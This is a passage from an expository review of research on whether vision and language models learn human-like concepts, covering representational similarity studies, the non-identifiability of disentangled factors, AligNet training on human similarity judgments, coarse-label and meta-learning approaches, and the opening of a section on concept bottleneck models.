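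The children saw six pairs of objects for six seconds each. The experimenter said which objects were modis in one, three or all six pairs, and said only "Look at these!" for the rest. Then the children had to find the modis among twelve new objects. In some versions the relevant property was easy to isolate, for instance because a modi appeared next to an object that differed from it only in shape. In others, irrelevant properties varied too.

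With one labelled pair in the easy version, children correctly identified every member of the shape categories, while the network's accuracy was 53%, near chance. The network did better on size, scoring 91% to the children's 69%. With the harder pairs and six labels, children scored 48% on size and the network scored 100%. Additional labels helped the network in several conditions but gave the children no reliable benefit overall.

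So the children came to the task already expecting shape to matter. The network had no such expectation, and size is presumably easy to compute from the number of coloured pixels. The supervision was also not quite equal. Only the network was given information about whether each unlabelled pair belonged to the same category, and it went through the training data 200 times. The scoring also differed. As Qiu and Leong describe it, the children's score counts only the category members they found, so a child who said yes to everything would get a perfect score, while the network's score also counts its mistakes on non-members. The exact gaps between the scores therefore mean little. The reversal between shape and size is harder to attribute to these differences, because they would have had to help each learner on one property and hurt it on the other.

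### What language models recover

When people talk about lizards, they mostly describe what lizards are and do, so a model that learns from text might come closer to human categories than one that learns from pixels. In 2023, *Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization* reported that language models organise concepts in ways strikingly similar to how WikiData, a large public database of facts, organises them. But WikiData records what institutions have agreed on, which may differ from what a person notices.

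A closer comparison uses the odd-one-out task. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million judgments about the 1,854 THINGS objects from language models and from multimodal models, which also take images, and extracted 66 dimensions from them. The dimensions were stable and interpretable, and grouped objects by kind much as people do. They also corresponded to activity in human brain areas that respond selectively to faces, bodies and places. According to Xinhua (2025), the multimodal models' choices were more consistent with human choices than the language models' were.

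The matching number of dimensions, 66 for the models and 66 for people in the full THINGS data, is weak evidence that their categories are alike. This kind of method fits a small set of non-negative dimensions to any consistent set of choices, and it produced 70 for VGG-16, whose categories differ from people's in the ways described above. The clustering by kind is better evidence, because VGG-16's dimensions were much more visual. Du and colleagues describe the models' representations as similar to human ones in fundamental ways but not identical.

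The odd-one-out task also favors language models, because people mostly answer it based on what things are, which is what text describes best. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) also studied properties that people know through their bodies, using existing human ratings of about 4,442 words on eighteen scales. Seven scales, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, do not concern a particular sense or movement. Six concern the senses, such as how much one experiences a flower by smelling it. Five concern movement, such as how much one experiences a flower through actions of the hands or the torso.

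The researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini the same instructions that people had received, with four rounds for each model. They then checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another.

| Scales | Comparisons (models × scales) | No evidence that the model agreed less |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 28 | 16 |
| Sensory | 24 | 4 |
| Motor | 20 | 2 |

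All six successes on the sensory and motor scales came from GPT-4, which, unlike GPT-3.5, had learned from images as well as text. To look for signs that this was the reason, Xu and colleagues measured how closely each scale is related to vision in the human ratings. Concreteness and how easily one can picture a word are closely related to vision, while taste is not. The strength of this relation explained about 70% of the variation across scales in how much GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5. The figure was 26% when they compared Gemini, which learned from images, with PaLM, which did not.

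GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differ in many other ways, and neither company has published enough about its training to isolate the effect of images. But a general improvement would not obviously favour the visual scales, so images probably contributed something. The touch scale also improved, perhaps because people can often see what a thing would feel like.

Xu and colleagues suggest that people seldom describe movement in text, or that movement depends more on having a body. If the first explanation is right, video of people handling things might supply much of what is missing.

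The ratings are also limited as evidence about a model's own features. Under the instructions for the excitement scale, the ratings are estimates of "how arousing human beings think each word is". A model could estimate this well from its knowledge of human concepts while relying on quite different features in its other work.

Shani and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *From Tokens to Thoughts* by reading the models' representations of words directly. They used data from classic psychology studies in which people judged how typical 1,049 items were of their categories, 34 in all. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin. Clusters of the models' representations matched the human categories well above chance. But the distance between an item and its category name was only weakly related to how typical people found the item.

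The models grouped robins and penguins as birds but captured much less of the structure within the category. Shani and colleagues attribute this to models and people optimising for different things. By their information-theoretic measure, the models' clusters are more compact than human categories, which keep detail that looks inefficient by this measure but may be useful for other purposes. The test used isolated words, whereas language models normally process words in context, and some of the missing detail may appear only there.

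### Reasons to expect a match

A vision network and a person work differently, but they learn from the same world. If the world favours certain categories, both might learn them. *Concept Safety* (Kaj_Sotala, 2015) discussed an early version of this idea, that there may be one best way to organise the data for a given task and kind of data, and that different learners would tend towards it. A commenter, jacob_cannell, gave the example that the first stage of visual processing in the brain's cortex responds to edges at particular angles, and networks that learn from natural photographs usually develop very similar edge detectors in their first layer.

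Kaj_Sotala replied that the existence of one best organisation would not be enough to show that networks share human concepts. The same organisation would also have to be best for both biological cells and digital computers, and evolution would have to have brought the brain close to it. These assumptions may hold for combining sight and touch, where people perform close to the statistical optimum in experiments. They are less likely to hold for abstract mathematics, which is too recent for evolution to have adapted the brain to it much. Another commenter pointed out that the best organisation also depends on the learner's goal, which matters a great deal for a network trained only to tell dog breeds apart.

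John Wentworth developed a fuller version, the natural abstraction hypothesis, in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). It claims that very little of the information about a system matters far away from it, that people's everyday concepts describe the short summary that does matter, and that a wide variety of learners will arrive at the same summaries. For instance, nobody across the room from a lizard can detect the motion of its individual molecules, but its position, its colour and whether it is alive all make a difference there. A learner predicting what happens across the room therefore has a reason to track the lizard and ignore the molecules.

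This argument is more convincing for objects than for the categories we put them in. Anyone trying to predict the lizard's movements can find its boundary, but whether it belongs with the fish or the leaf depends on what one wants to predict. Grouping by colour, for example, works well if the task is to find camouflaged things.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that as neural networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different data and for different tasks. Among 78 vision networks, those that could solve more tasks were also more similar to each other. Language models that predicted text better also had representations more similar to those of vision networks when the language models received captions and the vision networks received the matching photographs. But the similarity between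 language and vision reached only about 0.16, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The paper leaves open whether the rest is noise or a real difference.

Other evidence is mixed on whether independently trained networks end up with similar representations. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) cites a body of work in which they do, and its own method assumes a form of this hypothesis. But Muttenthaler and colleagues found that, before any retraining on human judgments, vision transformers with different training objectives had quite dissimilar representations. Classifiers were particularly different.

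In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single model, Gemma 3 4B, represents words and pictures similarly. They took its representation of a word such as "Jupiter" and adjusted the pixels of a grey image until the image had a similar representation at the same layer. Given a hint about the category, another model, GPT-5, recognised more than half of the animals made from the first layer. This shows that words and pictures can have similar representations in the early layers of one model. The experiment did not test whether separately trained models converge, since Gemma's layers learned to handle both kinds of input together.

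### Agreement between networks is not agreement with people

Even strong evidence that networks converge would not show that their features match human categories, because they could all converge on features that people don't use. For example, a hundred classifiers trained on the same photographs could all learn that fur texture predicts "cat", and would then resemble each other more than any of them resembles a person. Networks could also share the sensitivity to patterns invisible to people that Ilyas and colleagues described.

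The studies above contain several such cases. All five networks that Mahner and colleagues had rated leaned towards visual properties, a tendency they share with each other but not with people. Both families of language models that Xu and colleagues tested did worst on the scales that concern the body. ViT-L is the best of the three ImageNet classifiers at category boundaries but agrees least with people on coarse and fine triplets, so in that family, at least, better performance on the task did not mean closer agreement with people.

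Defenders of convergence can reply that these systems are narrow or outdated. Telling a thousand classes apart is a small part of understanding the world, and a model that has to do many things can rely on fewer shortcuts. Gemini 2.5 Pro's near-human score on coarse triplets is consistent with this reply. But Gemini also learned from an enormous amount of text that uses human categories, so its score doesn't show whether a learner would arrive at those categories from the world alone or whether the model picked them up from us. The difference may not matter to someone who only wants a system that shares human concepts, but it matters for predicting what a system would learn in a field where people have written little.

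### Why data alone cannot single out the human features

There is also a mathematical reason not to rely on the data. Suppose a few underlying factors, such as how animal-like and how green a thing is, vary independently and together determine each picture. Locatello and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that, without further assumptions, a network cannot recover these factors from unlabelled pictures, however many it has.

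To state the theorem, let z = (z₁, ..., z_d) be the factors, with d at least 2, and suppose they are independent, so that their joint density is the product p(z₁) × ... × p(z_d). Then there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which

- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, and
- almost everywhere, every coordinate of f(z) changes when any one of the original factors changes.

The second condition means that the new coordinates are thoroughly mixed, so none of them stands for a single original factor.

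Let h be the process that turns factors into pictures, so x = h(z). In terms of the mixed factors z′ = f(z), the same picture is h(f⁻¹(z′)). The pictures could therefore come from the factors z through h, or from the factors z′ through a process that undoes the mixing and then applies h. Both accounts produce the same pictures with the same frequencies, so a learner that sees only pictures has no evidence for one over the other.

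The proof is easy to follow for two factors with a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean zero and variance one). Call them a for "animal" and g for "green", and define

u = (a + g)/√2 and v = (a − g)/√2.

Both u and v are normal with mean zero, and each has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so they are independent because they are jointly normal. The pair (u, v) therefore has the same distribution as (a, g), although each new variable depends on both old ones. A plot of a against g is a round cloud that looks the same however we turn the axes. Almost any other angle would work too, so there are infinitely many solutions.

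If the factors are not normal, we first transform each one separately into a standard normal variable by replacing z_i with Φ⁻¹(F_i(z_i)), where F_i is the cumulative distribution function of factor i and Φ is that of the standard normal. Then we rotate the axes and undo the first transformation.

The scores from the earlier lizard example show what this means for comparisons with people.

| | Animal | Green | u | v |
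|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 1.5 | 1 | 1.77 | 0.35 |
| Fish | 1.5 | 0 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Leaf | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

The dot products, such as 2.25 for lizard and fish, are the same in both versions. A network whose two units compute u and v would therefore make the same odd-one-out choices as one with units for "animal" and "green", and would get the same RSA score. But we could not truthfully explain the first network's choices by naming either of its units. Agreement about similarity is evidence that the representation contains the right information, but it doesn't establish that any single unit stands for a human concept.

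A further assumption can rule out some alternative features. SPoSE, the method behind the THINGS dimensions, forbids negative scores, and this alone excludes the (u, v) version, in which the leaf scores −0.71. If the factors are not normally distributed and the process that mixes them is linear, the standard technique of independent component analysis can recover them, up to their order and scale. The functions f that the theorem needs are curved for such factors, so the assumption of linearity excludes them.

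The architecture and training of real networks make some functions much easier to learn than others, so the theorem does not show that networks will fail to learn human features. Someone who believes in natural abstractions can accept the theorem and say that people and networks share the extra assumptions, such as a preference for simple descriptions. But the argument then has to rest on those assumptions rather than on the amount of data. The theorem also concerns independent features, while human categories are rarely independent. Leaves, for example, are more likely to be green than fire engines are.

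Locatello and colleagues also tested the assumptions built into existing methods in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, using methods designed to separate the underlying factors. The random starting point and the settings often mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels.

Dhimoila and colleagues met a similar problem when they tried to match concepts between two models. Their method describes each model's representations with a learned dictionary of concepts. If researchers know which representations in the two models belong to the same input, they can train the dictionaries to describe both in the same way. Without such pairs, they can only train the concepts to have the same overall distribution in both models. In the simplest case, where all the maps are linear, this only makes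 the variances and covariances agree, so the axes can still rotate, as in the example of "animal" and "green". The unpaired objectives also failed to match the models input by input on real representations.

Dhimoila and colleagues largely solved this by giving the method a small number of known pairs. Pairing only 1% of the data was enough to recover the input-by-input match. They also showed people the pictures that most strongly activated a concept in one model and asked them to pick its counterpart in the other. The odds of a correct choice were 2.75 times as high for well-matched concepts as for models trained without any matching. The pairs in this study linked one model to another, but human similarity judgments could be used in the same way to link a model to people.

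## Training networks on human judgments

Photographs can be grouped in many ways, and human similarity judgments can teach a network which groupings people use. The THINGS collection contains 4.7 million of these judgments. Muttenthaler and colleagues continued training two vision networks directly on them, to make the networks' odd-one-out choices match people's. In almost every run, the network became worse at learning new categories from a single example. It also matched people on THINGS less well than networks trained by a more indirect method.

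The probable reason is that the 4.7 million judgments cover only 1,854 photographs. A large network can learn where to place those photographs without learning anything that carries over to others. The researchers published the indirect method, AligNet, in *Nature* in November 2025. It uses the human judgments to make a limited correction to one network, which then judges millions of triplets of other photographs. That network's answers become the training data for further networks.

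### Fitting a teacher to people

The corrected network is called the teacher. It is a large version of SigLIP. Its weights stay fixed, and only a linear map applied to its output changes. If x is the teacher's representation of a photograph, the corrected representation is

x′ = Wx + b,

where W is a square table of weights and b is a list of offsets. The map can stretch directions that matter to people and shrink others, but it cannot add information that x lacks.

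To choose W and b well, it helps to know how much people agree about each triplet. Most triplets in THINGS were answered by only one person, so the raw data don't show this. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore first fitted VICE, the successor to SPoSE, which estimates each object's score on each dimension and how uncertain that score is. They drew 50 plausible sets of scores, computed the choice probabilities for each set, and averaged those probabilities to get p* for each of the three pairs in a triplet.

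The teacher has its own probability q for each pair, from the same softmax rule as before. The mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p*‖q) = Σ p* ln(p*/q),

where the sum runs over the three pairs. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and positive otherwise. The full objective is the average divergence plus a penalty:

average of D(p*‖q) + λ‖W − w̄I‖².

Here I is the identity matrix and w̄ is the average of the weights on the diagonal of W. A multiple of the identity only rescales the representation, so the penalty discourages the map from changing which pictures are close neighbours. The teacher already distinguishes similar breeds of dog fairly well, and the researchers wanted to preserve that ability.

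The lizard, the fish and the leaf show how the divergence works. The network in the earlier example gave lizard–fish a probability of 0.23, lizard–leaf 0.63 and fish–leaf 0.14. Suppose the human probabilities are 0.8 for lizard–fish and 0.1 for each of the other pairs. The divergence is then

0.8 ln(0.8/0.23) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.63) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.14) ≈ 0.997 − 0.184 − 0.034 ≈ 0.78 nats,

where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.

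The derivative of the divergence with respect to each similarity is q − p*, which is −0.57 for lizard–fish, +0.53 for lizard–leaf and +0.04 for fish–leaf. Training moves against the derivative, so it raises the similarity of lizard and fish, lowers that of lizard and leaf by nearly as much, and hardly changes that of fish and leaf. The derivatives reach zero when lizard–fish exceeds each of the other similarities by ln 8, or about 2.08, because the network's probabilities are then 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which match p*.

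If the network learned from only one person's answer, the loss would be −ln 0.23, or about 1.47, and it would keep falling as the network's probability for lizard–fish approached 1. Training would then push the network towards certainty even on triplets on which people disagree.

The linear map raised the teacher's accuracy on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%, where the noise ceiling is 66.7%.

### Ten million triplets that nobody judged

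The researchers next applied the corrected teacher to the 1.28 million training photographs in ImageNet. They grouped the resulting representations with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of k centres. They then drew ten million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another.

Without the clusters, a random triplet would nearly always contain three unrelated things. Networks trained on random triplets did clearly worse at one-shot learning, in which a classifier sees one labelled example per class. Drawing the two similar pictures from the same ImageNet class worked about as well as using clusters, so the method can use labels but doesn't need them.

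For every triplet, the teacher supplies its three probabilities instead of just its preferred answer. A second network, the student, learns to reproduce them. If S′ stands for the teacher's three similarities and S† for the student's, the objective is

average of D(softmax(S′/τ′) ‖ softmax(S†/τ†)) + λ‖θ* − θ†‖².

The temperatures τ′ and τ† set how large a gap in similarity must be before it counts as a clear preference. Muttenthaler and colleagues set τ′ to 1 and τ† to 100, so a gap of 2.08 in the teacher's dot products expresses the same preference as a gap of about 208 in the student's. The last term penalises large differences between the student's weights θ† and its weights before this training, θ*, so the student keeps most of what it had already learned.

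The divergence depends only on dot products, so AligNet can move the lizard closer to the fish without creating a single unit for "animal". Moving them closer therefore doesn't show whether its features are any easier for people to read.

### What the students learned

After training, seven students with different kinds of original training all matched the majority of participants on 66% to 69% of the coarse triplets in Levels. The table compares these scores with their earlier ones and with those from two partial versions of the method. One fits only a linear map to the human judgments and leaves the student's weights unchanged. The other trains the student on an uncorrected teacher, so it uses no human similarity judgments.

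| Coarse triplets (%) | Before | Linear map only | Uncorrected teacher | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 40 | 46 | 59 | 67 |
| ViT-B | 36 | 41 | 56 | 68 |
| ViT-L | 35 | 42 | 58 | 69 |
| CapPa | 43 | 67 | 54 | 66 |
| DINOv1 | 52 | 58 | 56 | 66 |
| DINOv2 | 57 | 66 | 49 | 69 |
| SigLIP | 47 | 68 | 52 | 68 |

For SigLIP and CapPa, which learned from captions, the linear map did as well as the whole procedure. The three ImageNet classifiers needed new weights, and more than half of their improvement came from imitating a better teacher network that had not been fitted to human judgments. For DINOv2, imitating the uncorrected teacher made things worse, and only the corrected teacher helped.

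The human correction seems to add something that people recognise. In a follow-up study, when students of the corrected and uncorrected teachers gave different answers for a triplet, every participant agreed more often with the corrected teacher's student.

The gains were smaller on fine triplets, where the students reached 59% to 63%. DINOv1 was at 63% before and stayed there. The others' improvement is a little surprising, because THINGS has only one photograph of each kind of object and so no comparisons between two pictures of the same breed of dog. At category boundaries, all seven scored 93% or 94%, including CapPa, which had started at 70%.

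After AligNet, the students' uncertainty also became more like people's, in that they were less certain about the choices that people found hard. On coarse triplets, the correlation between the students' uncertainty and people's response times had been 0.18 at most. It rose to between 0.48 and 0.51 according to the study's main text, but to closer to 0.4 according to its supplement.

AligNet often helped with ordinary tasks too. One-shot accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset, and DINOv2 became 2.7 times as accurate at identifying cat and dog breeds. The students also did better when the test data differed from the training data, such as when they had to recognise poodles as dogs after training on only Dalmatians and schnauzers. On ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs chosen because classifiers mislabel them, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

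Muttenthaler and colleagues found that students of the uncorrected teacher also got most of the one-shot improvement, so human judgments can't be credited with all of it. The corrected teacher had a small but statistically reliable advantage over the uncorrected one. The results therefore support the claim that a network can become much more human-like without losing its usefulness, but they give weaker support to the claim that being human-like made it more useful.

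Training on human-like similarities also does not replace other training. A ViT-B trained from random weights on AligNet triplets alone came close to the other students on THINGS, but its one-shot accuracy on ImageNet was about 27%, compared with 56% for a SigLIP network of the same size.

### Training on where people look

An older approach uses human data about which parts of a picture matter. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel et al., 2022) compared networks' saliency maps with maps of the regions people consider important, including those from the ClickMe game. Across 84 networks trained on ImageNet, it found a trade-off between accuracy and similarity to the human maps, with the most accurate recent networks matching those maps less closely than some less accurate networks did.

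They then added this agreement to the training objective. For a picture with human map φ, let g be the network's own map, which shows how strongly a small change to each pixel would affect its output. The harmonization loss is

classification loss + λ₁ Σᵢ ‖[z(Pᵢ(g))]₊ − [z(Pᵢ(φ))]₊‖ + λ₂‖θ‖².

Pᵢ copies a map at the i-th of several levels of detail, from sharp to coarse. Since the two maps use different units, z rescales each copy to mean zero and standard deviation one. The plus sign sets negative values to zero, so the comparison covers only regions of above-average importance. The last term is an ordinary penalty on large weights θ.

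Using several levels of detail makes sense because players paint roughly. A player who marks the lizard's head may miss its edge by a few pixels. The coarser copies reduce the penalty for such small errors but still penalise a network that relies on the branch.

Fel and colleagues reported that harmonized networks agreed much better with people and also classified more accurately. This is evidence that the trade-off between accuracy and agreement with people came from how the networks were trained and was avoidable.

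The same group later found a similar pattern in the brains of monkeys. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (Linsley et al., 2023) reports that networks have become worse at predicting the activity of neurons in a high-level visual area as their ImageNet accuracy has risen. Harmonized training improved these predictions too.

The method has the same limitation for explanation as the maps it learns from. It would penalise the wolf classifier for relying on snow, but a network can rely on the right region and still use a property that no person would mention. Similarity judgments give some information about which property matters but none about its location, so the two kinds of data complement each other.

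### Eight broad classes

Networks might not need human judgments to learn the broad divisions that people use. Mehta and Bonner trained networks from scratch to sort ImageNet photographs into very few classes, and produced the class labels automatically.

They started with the representations that an existing network, such as CLIP, gives to 1.26 million photographs. They computed the principal components, which are the directions along which these representations vary most, in descending order. For each component, half of the photographs score above the median and half below, so each photograph gets a 1 or a 0. With n components, the class number is

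y = Σⱼ 2ⁿ⁻ʲ bⱼ, for j = 1 to n,

where bⱼ is the photograph's 1 or 0 on component j. A photograph with the pattern 1, 0, 1 belongs to class 4 + 0 + 1 = 5. One component gives two classes, three give eight, and six give 64. CLIP's first component mostly separates natural objects from manufactured ones. The second has big cats at one end and fruit on branches at the other.

The main experiments used a small network similar to AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. Mehta and Bonner trained every network on the same photographs with the same settings, changing only the labels, and repeated each kind of training three times from different starting points. They used RSA to compare the networks' similarities with those from the 66 THINGS dimensions.

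Networks trained on eight CLIP-derived classes agreed with people more than networks trained on ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes did. They also scored higher than all the existing models in the comparison, including several CLIP and DINO models trained on far more data. Networks trained with coarse labels on only 10,000 photographs, about 1% of the training set, still agreed with people more than networks trained with 1,000 classes on the full set did. The advantage over 1,000 classes also appeared in three larger, more modern architectures.

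A plausible explanation is that training with 1,000 classes doesn't reward a network for placing a lizard near a fish. With eight classes, hundreds of different things share a label, so the network has to find something they have in common. Plots of the learned representations show animals, food and vehicles in fairly distinct groups, although none of the eight labels stands for any of these categories.

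Discarding detail from an ordinary classifier does not have the same effect as coarse training. Mehta and Bonner kept only the leading principal components of each network's representation. With three or more components, the coarsely trained network agreed with people better than the ordinary classifier did.

The test probably also contributed to the result, since a network can get a good RSA score by getting the broad divisions right. The researchers checked individual objects too, and the eight-class network did better on 82% of them. But each object's score covers its similarity to all the others, so a lizard's score depends mostly on comparisons with things like hammers, cakes and buses, and little on whether the network places it closer to a gecko or a crocodile. The fine triplets in Levels would be a better test of such distinctions. Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that people must learn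 more than a handful of broad classes to make fine distinctions.

The researchers cite AligNet but did not include its models in the comparison, so the study does not show that coarse labels work better than training on human judgments. They also did not test whether the differences from the existing models were statistically significant.

### Do the labels carry human knowledge?

CLIP learned from captions that people wrote, so its main components may already follow human categories. In that case, training on the eight classes would be an indirect way of training on human knowledge. An eight-class label contains at most three bits of information, but Mehta and Bonner point out that this limit doesn't apply to the knowledge used to choose the classes.

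They tried several other sources of labels:

| Source of the labels | Human categories behind it | Better agreement with people than 1,000 classes? |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Captions | Yes, from 2 classes |
| AlexNet and a vision transformer | ImageNet labels | Yes, from 2 classes |
| DINOv3 | No labels or captions | Yes, from 8 classes |
| WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy | The hierarchy itself | Yes, from 10 classes |
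| Three yes-or-no distinctions | Natural or artificial, small or large, indoors or outdoors | Yes, with 8 classes |

Most of these cannot answer the objection, because AlexNet and the vision transformer had learned from ImageNet's human labels, and people wrote the WordNet hierarchy and chose the three distinctions. DINOv3 is the important case because it learned from photographs alone. Its labels gave no reliable advantage with two or four classes, but they did with eight or more, so the advantage does not require captions or category labels from people. People did take and select the photographs, which may favour objects people care about, but this is much weaker human guidance.

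As a control, the researchers shrank each photograph to 64 by 64 pixels and made labels by dividing the photographs along the principal components of the pixel values, which mostly separates them by things like brightness and contrast. Networks trained on these labels matched activity in high-level visual areas of the brain less well than untrained networks did. The classes therefore have to reflect something about what the pictures show, not just be few in number. A network that learned without labels can evidently supply enough of that information.

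### Similarity that changes with context

AligNet gives each pair of pictures a single similarity score, which its developers list as a limitation. Born and colleagues address this with a method that makes similarity depend on context. For example, when the context is a picture of a deer, a horse-drawn cart can be closer to a dog than to a canoe. They applied the method to networks with and without AligNet training, so their work also provides an independent test of AligNet.

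For each context c, the table of weights is A_c = B_cᵀB_c, where B_c has only 16 or 32 rows, while each picture's representation has 768 numbers. Applying the table is equivalent to projecting both pictures onto 16 or 32 directions that suit the context and taking the dot product of the projections. Training used about a million odd-one-out problems, with penalties that kept the similarities close to the original ones unless the human choices supported changing them.

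The table shows how often two of the networks made the same choice as a person. "Adapted" means the researchers fitted a single linear map to the new judgments and ignored the context.

| Same choice as a person (%) | As supplied | Adapted | With context |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 39 | 46 | 54 |
| ViT after AligNet | 58 | 59 | 67 |
| SigLIP | 47 | 58 | 68 |
| SigLIP after AligNet | 57 | 60 | 69 |

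AligNet did not use these judgments, but it still improved both networks by at least 10 points. This is good evidence that the networks learned something general about how people judge similarity. Adding context then gained another eight or nine points, so even after training on human judgments, fixed similarities don't capture a substantial part of how people judge.

With context included, AligNet made almost no difference to SigLIP but a 13-point difference to ViT. On Levels, the linear maps also made a much bigger difference to ViT than to SigLIP.

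The judgments have two weaknesses. Only one person saw each trial, so it's unclear whether a choice reflects that person's preference or what most people would choose. The conversion into odd-one-out problems also assumes that two pictures chosen for their similarity to the central one are similar to each other, which may not be true. For example, someone looking at a deer might choose a horse because it is an animal and a forest because deer live there.

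Born and colleagues note that their model can reweight any direction in the representation, whereas people can shift their attention only between certain established dimensions, such as size or colour. The model may therefore predict that the canoe is the odd one out by emphasising a mixture of properties that nobody could attend to, which would complicate any explanation of these choices.

### Learning to learn new categories

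People constantly sort things in new ways, and they can often work out which property matters from a few examples. Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, suggest that human representations are structured the way they are because they have to support this kind of learning. They tested the idea by training networks to learn new categories quickly, without any human similarity judgments.

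The tasks required thousands of categories, which came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a representation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Applied to CLIP, it produced features that respond to, for example, fabric items, small animals or kitchen objects. Each feature defined a task in which the category consisted of the pictures that activated the feature.

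A transformer then received a sequence of pictures and predicted whether each one belonged to the category and how strongly it activated the feature. After each prediction, it received the correct answer. The category changed from one sequence to the next, so the transformer had to infer each new rule from the earlier pictures and answers. Learning how to learn in this way is called meta-learning.

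An existing image network with fixed weights processed the pictures, and a trainable linear map passed its output to the transformer. For comparisons with people, Demircan and colleagues kept only this map and discarded the rest of the transformer. The result has the same form as AligNet's corrected teacher, but the map was fitted to support learning rather than to match human answers.

They tried this with four image networks and scored the fit to people's choices with McFadden's R². For an odd-one-out task, this is 1 − L/ln 3, where L is the average of −ln(the probability that the model gave to the person's choice) and ln 3 is the value of L for guessing. A model that always gives the person's choice a probability of one half would score 1 − 0.69/1.10, or about 0.37.

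The learned map improved the fit to the THINGS judgments for all four networks. On Levels, it helped in 11 of 12 comparisons, with no clear difference for CLIP on triplets from a single category. In another experiment, people used feedback on each picture to learn a hidden rule, such as whether an object belonged in a kitchen. For all four networks, a simple learner predicted people's successive choices better with the new representations. In a similar experiment with rewards, predictions improved for only two of the four.

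The most informative comparison is with a network that learned the same tasks all at once, with a separate output for each. It received the same information about which pictures belonged to which categories but never had to infer a category from examples. It matched people less well in most comparisons. So the benefit came at least partly from having to learn quickly, not just from exposure to a large set of sensible categories.

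The gains also depended on the categories. They were mostly smaller when the tasks came from CLIP's raw activations, which mix several properties, or from features at an earlier layer, which respond more to textures and parts of objects. The researchers used no human judgments, but all three sets of tasks came from CLIP, which had learned from human descriptions, so the objection about captions applies here too. Repeating the experiment with tasks from a network like DINOv3 would help to separate the effect of meta-learning from that of CLIP's knowledge.

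### When human similarity is a poor guide

Training a network to agree better with people can make it worse at other tasks. The clearest case is training directly on THINGS, which damaged one-shot learning. In earlier work with linear maps, Muttenthaler and colleagues also found that a map fitted only to broad human similarities agreed slightly better with people, but did worse on other tasks, than one that also preserved each picture's close neighbours. The penalties in AligNet are meant to prevent this loss of performance.

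They mostly succeed, but Muttenthaler and colleagues report several exceptions. SigLIP became slightly worse at recognising blurred or noisy photographs and artistic renderings such as sketches and sculptures. SigLIP 2, a stronger successor, gained little or nothing on altered versions of ImageNet and sometimes got worse. DINOv1 became worse at judging which of two distorted image patches people find more similar to the original. This made it less human-like, but at a level of detail that the THINGS judgments don't cover.

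The researchers aimed to improve broad categories, so the remaining problems caused by blur or style are not surprising. A strong network also has less to gain than a weaker one from imitating AligNet's teacher, though its performance could suffer about as much.

The similarities people notice are useful for many everyday tasks, but not all. A system that looks for diseased leaves has to treat two leaves of the same plant as very different if one has a few yellow spots, while most people shown those leaves and a lizard would immediately pair the leaves. Muttenthaler and colleagues themselves say that perfect agreement with human judgments may not be desirable, because those judgments contain errors and contradictions.

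### Whose judgments the network copies

AligNet extends the answers of the THINGS participants to ten million triplets that no person has seen. Where the teacher predicts people's answers wrongly, the students learn its mistakes, and more triplets from the same teacher would not correct them. In a separate set of similarity ratings, AligNet clearly improved agreement about animals and cars, but not about fruit, furniture or vegetables. The researchers suspect that THINGS contains too few objects of those kinds.

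In AligNet's soft labels, a probability of 0.8 for lizard and fish could mean that everyone leans moderately towards that pair, or that four people in five are sure of it and the fifth is equally sure of something else. AligNet treats both cases as uncertainty. Since much of the noise in THINGS is probably stable disagreement, much of the uncertainty the student learns may be disagreement between people who are sure of their answers. This makes no difference for predicting a crowd's answers, but a system that has to explain something to one person would need to identify which view that person holds.

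The tests provide little evidence about people outside the groups that supplied the data. THINGS uses objects that can be named in American English, and the participants in Levels were aged 18 to 50 and fluent in English. A network could agree with both groups and still sort plants too crudely for a botanist, or group household objects in a way that makes little sense where people use them differently.

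## Models that decide through named concepts

Developers can build a network with units that stand for named concepts. A concept bottleneck model, for example, first predicts a list of concepts, such as "black wing" and "yellow breast", and then makes its decision from those predictions alone. Training on human similarity judgments, by contrast, can move a network's representations of lizards closer to those of fish, but it doesn't give the network a unit that people can identify as "animal".

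Early versions of these models recognised faces and animals in 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea by showing that almost any modern network can be turned into such a model. The developer resizes one layer so that it has one unit per concept, and adds a penalty whenever a unit's output differs from the concept's label.

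### Training the two stages

The model is f(g(x)). The first stage, g, turns a picture x into predictions for k concepts, and the second stage, f, turns those predictions into an answer. Each training picture needs a label y for the answer and a label cⱼ for every concept. Joint training adjusts both stages at once to minimise

Σ [ L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_j(gⱼ(x), cⱼ) ],

where the outer sum runs over the training pictures, L_Y measures errors in the answer and L_j measures errors in concept j. The weight λ sets how much the concepts matter. If it is zero, the result is an ordinary network whose units have no reason to match their names.

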